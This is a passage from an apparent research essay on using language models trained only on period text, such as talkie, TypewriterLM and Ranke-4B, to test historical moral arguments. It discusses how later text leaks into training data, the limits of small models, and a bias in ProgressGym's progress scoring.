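| Ranke-4B | From scratch, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | Only text from before the cutoff, by its makers' account |
| talkie | From scratch | 13 billion | Old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, then ratings from and chats with modern Claude models |
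| TypewriterLM | From scratch | 7.24 billion | Replies built almost entirely from the words of pre-1913 passages |

ProgressGym's models are not period-trained, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any from the 13th century. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, says of a similar case that a fine-tuned modern model has no true cutoff. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean the old texts and put them into modern English. When asked how God and the king are related, their 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the king God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a 13th-century writer. The researchers acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The models also gave similar answers to basic moral questions across the centuries.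 Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the stability of basic morality, but modern values left over from Llama 3 could produce the same result.

Ranke-4B fits the experiment better. It was trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish. Its several training cutoffs are especially useful because an argument published in 1920 would be new to the 1913 version and possibly familiar to the 1946 version. SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich* reports that the team also wants assistant training to interfere as little as possible with the moral judgments a model acquires in pretraining, and lists the models as awaiting public release.

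Talkie comes with what its makers call a modern twin, a model with the same architecture and amount of training computation but trained on web text. Repeating an experiment on the twin can show whether a result depends on the period text, though the twin isn't a perfect control, because web text differs from old books in subject and quality as well as date. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people converse with talkie or GPT-5.5, and they point out that no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff. This limitation matters less for comparing the two routes, because every arm starts from the same model.

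### Later text in an old model

It is difficult to keep later text out of the training data. Talkie's answers include some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced the leak to a long-running series that the archive had dated by its first volume. Testing arguments against segregation on such a model would be unreliable. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are harder to find than leaked facts, because someone has to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them.

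TypewriterLM was tested for leaks of information from after its cutoff with questions about historical events. Its better version correctly explained and dated 6.2% of events from before the cutoff and 0.1% of later ones. The second figure is only limited reassurance, because the model also recalls few of the earlier events. If 5% of the later events had leaked and the model recalled them as poorly as earlier ones, it would answer only about 0.3% of the later questions correctly.

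Before using an argument, a researcher could measure how surprising its text is to the model in bits per byte:

surprise = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

A lower score means the model predicts the text more easily. For both talkie and TypewriterLM, descriptions of events score higher when the events happened after the model's cutoff. An unexpectedly low score for a later reformer's text could therefore mean that later writing leaked into the training data. But unfamiliar words in later prose also raise the score, so the researcher should compare it with the modern twin's score for the same text and with scores for other writing from the same year.

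If a modern model writes the paraphrases or the description documents, it may add modern ideas that the original argument lacked, so the same model should also write the controls. Assistant training can introduce modern ideas too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers during training, and talkie's makers say that such feedback inevitably shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the date limit to assistant training as well as pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that post-training selectively rewires moral distinctions that models acquire in pretraining, so a conversational version may already have shifted towards modern values before it reads any of the arguments.

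### Small models that follow instructions poorly

A researcher could avoid that problem by using the base model, but a base model only continues text, so it won't reliably answer a survey. The researcher could instead give it an unfinished letter to a newspaper, ending "the keeping of hens in such cages ought to be", and compare the probabilities of "forbidden" and "permitted". For the choice test, the model could complete a cook's order to a grocer. This method works on any model whose probabilities are available, and it avoids asking a weak model to follow instructions. Even after training aimed at instruction-following, talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to only 3.4 out of 5.

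Limited ability is harder to work around. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 49.8%, against 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of its size. Poor scans of old books are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation, though simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. If talkie accepted an argument about hens but didn't apply it to fish, it might simply have failed to make the inference. The researcher should first check that talkie can apply a rule to new cases on a neutral subject, such as grammar or a shop's prices.

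The context window also limits how much text a prompt can hold. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens at once, enough for about 16 documents of the length Slocum's team used to implant false facts, while that team trained on 40,000 documents.

### Agreement with the present

If a model from 1913 read a later reformer and came to agree with most people today, that would not necessarily be moral progress. Yet one of ProgressGym's scores partly relies on the assumption that agreeing with later views is progress. ProgressGym compares a model's answers with those of the models for each century. For each century, it takes the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results.

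Suppose one model's similarities to three centuries, from earliest to latest, are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Its score is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.9. A second model with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 2.7. The second model scores higher because it more closely resembles the latest century, regardless of what people valued then. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral, and it does avoid naming the values that count as progress, but it still favors whichever values came last.

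People disagree about what moral progress is. Leach (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern*, notes that many scholars think it involves growing concern for the welfare of others. By that standard, accepting Singer's argument would be progress. But we would still need to justify that standard, and we can't do so by citing when most people came to accept it.

The researcher should therefore include reforms that people later abandoned. The United States banned most sales of alcohol in 1920 and ended the ban in 1933. If arguments for Prohibition had moved a model with a 1913 cutoff to support it, a researcher would have counted the change as progress when scoring the model by the law of 1925, but as a mistake when scoring it by the law of 1935.
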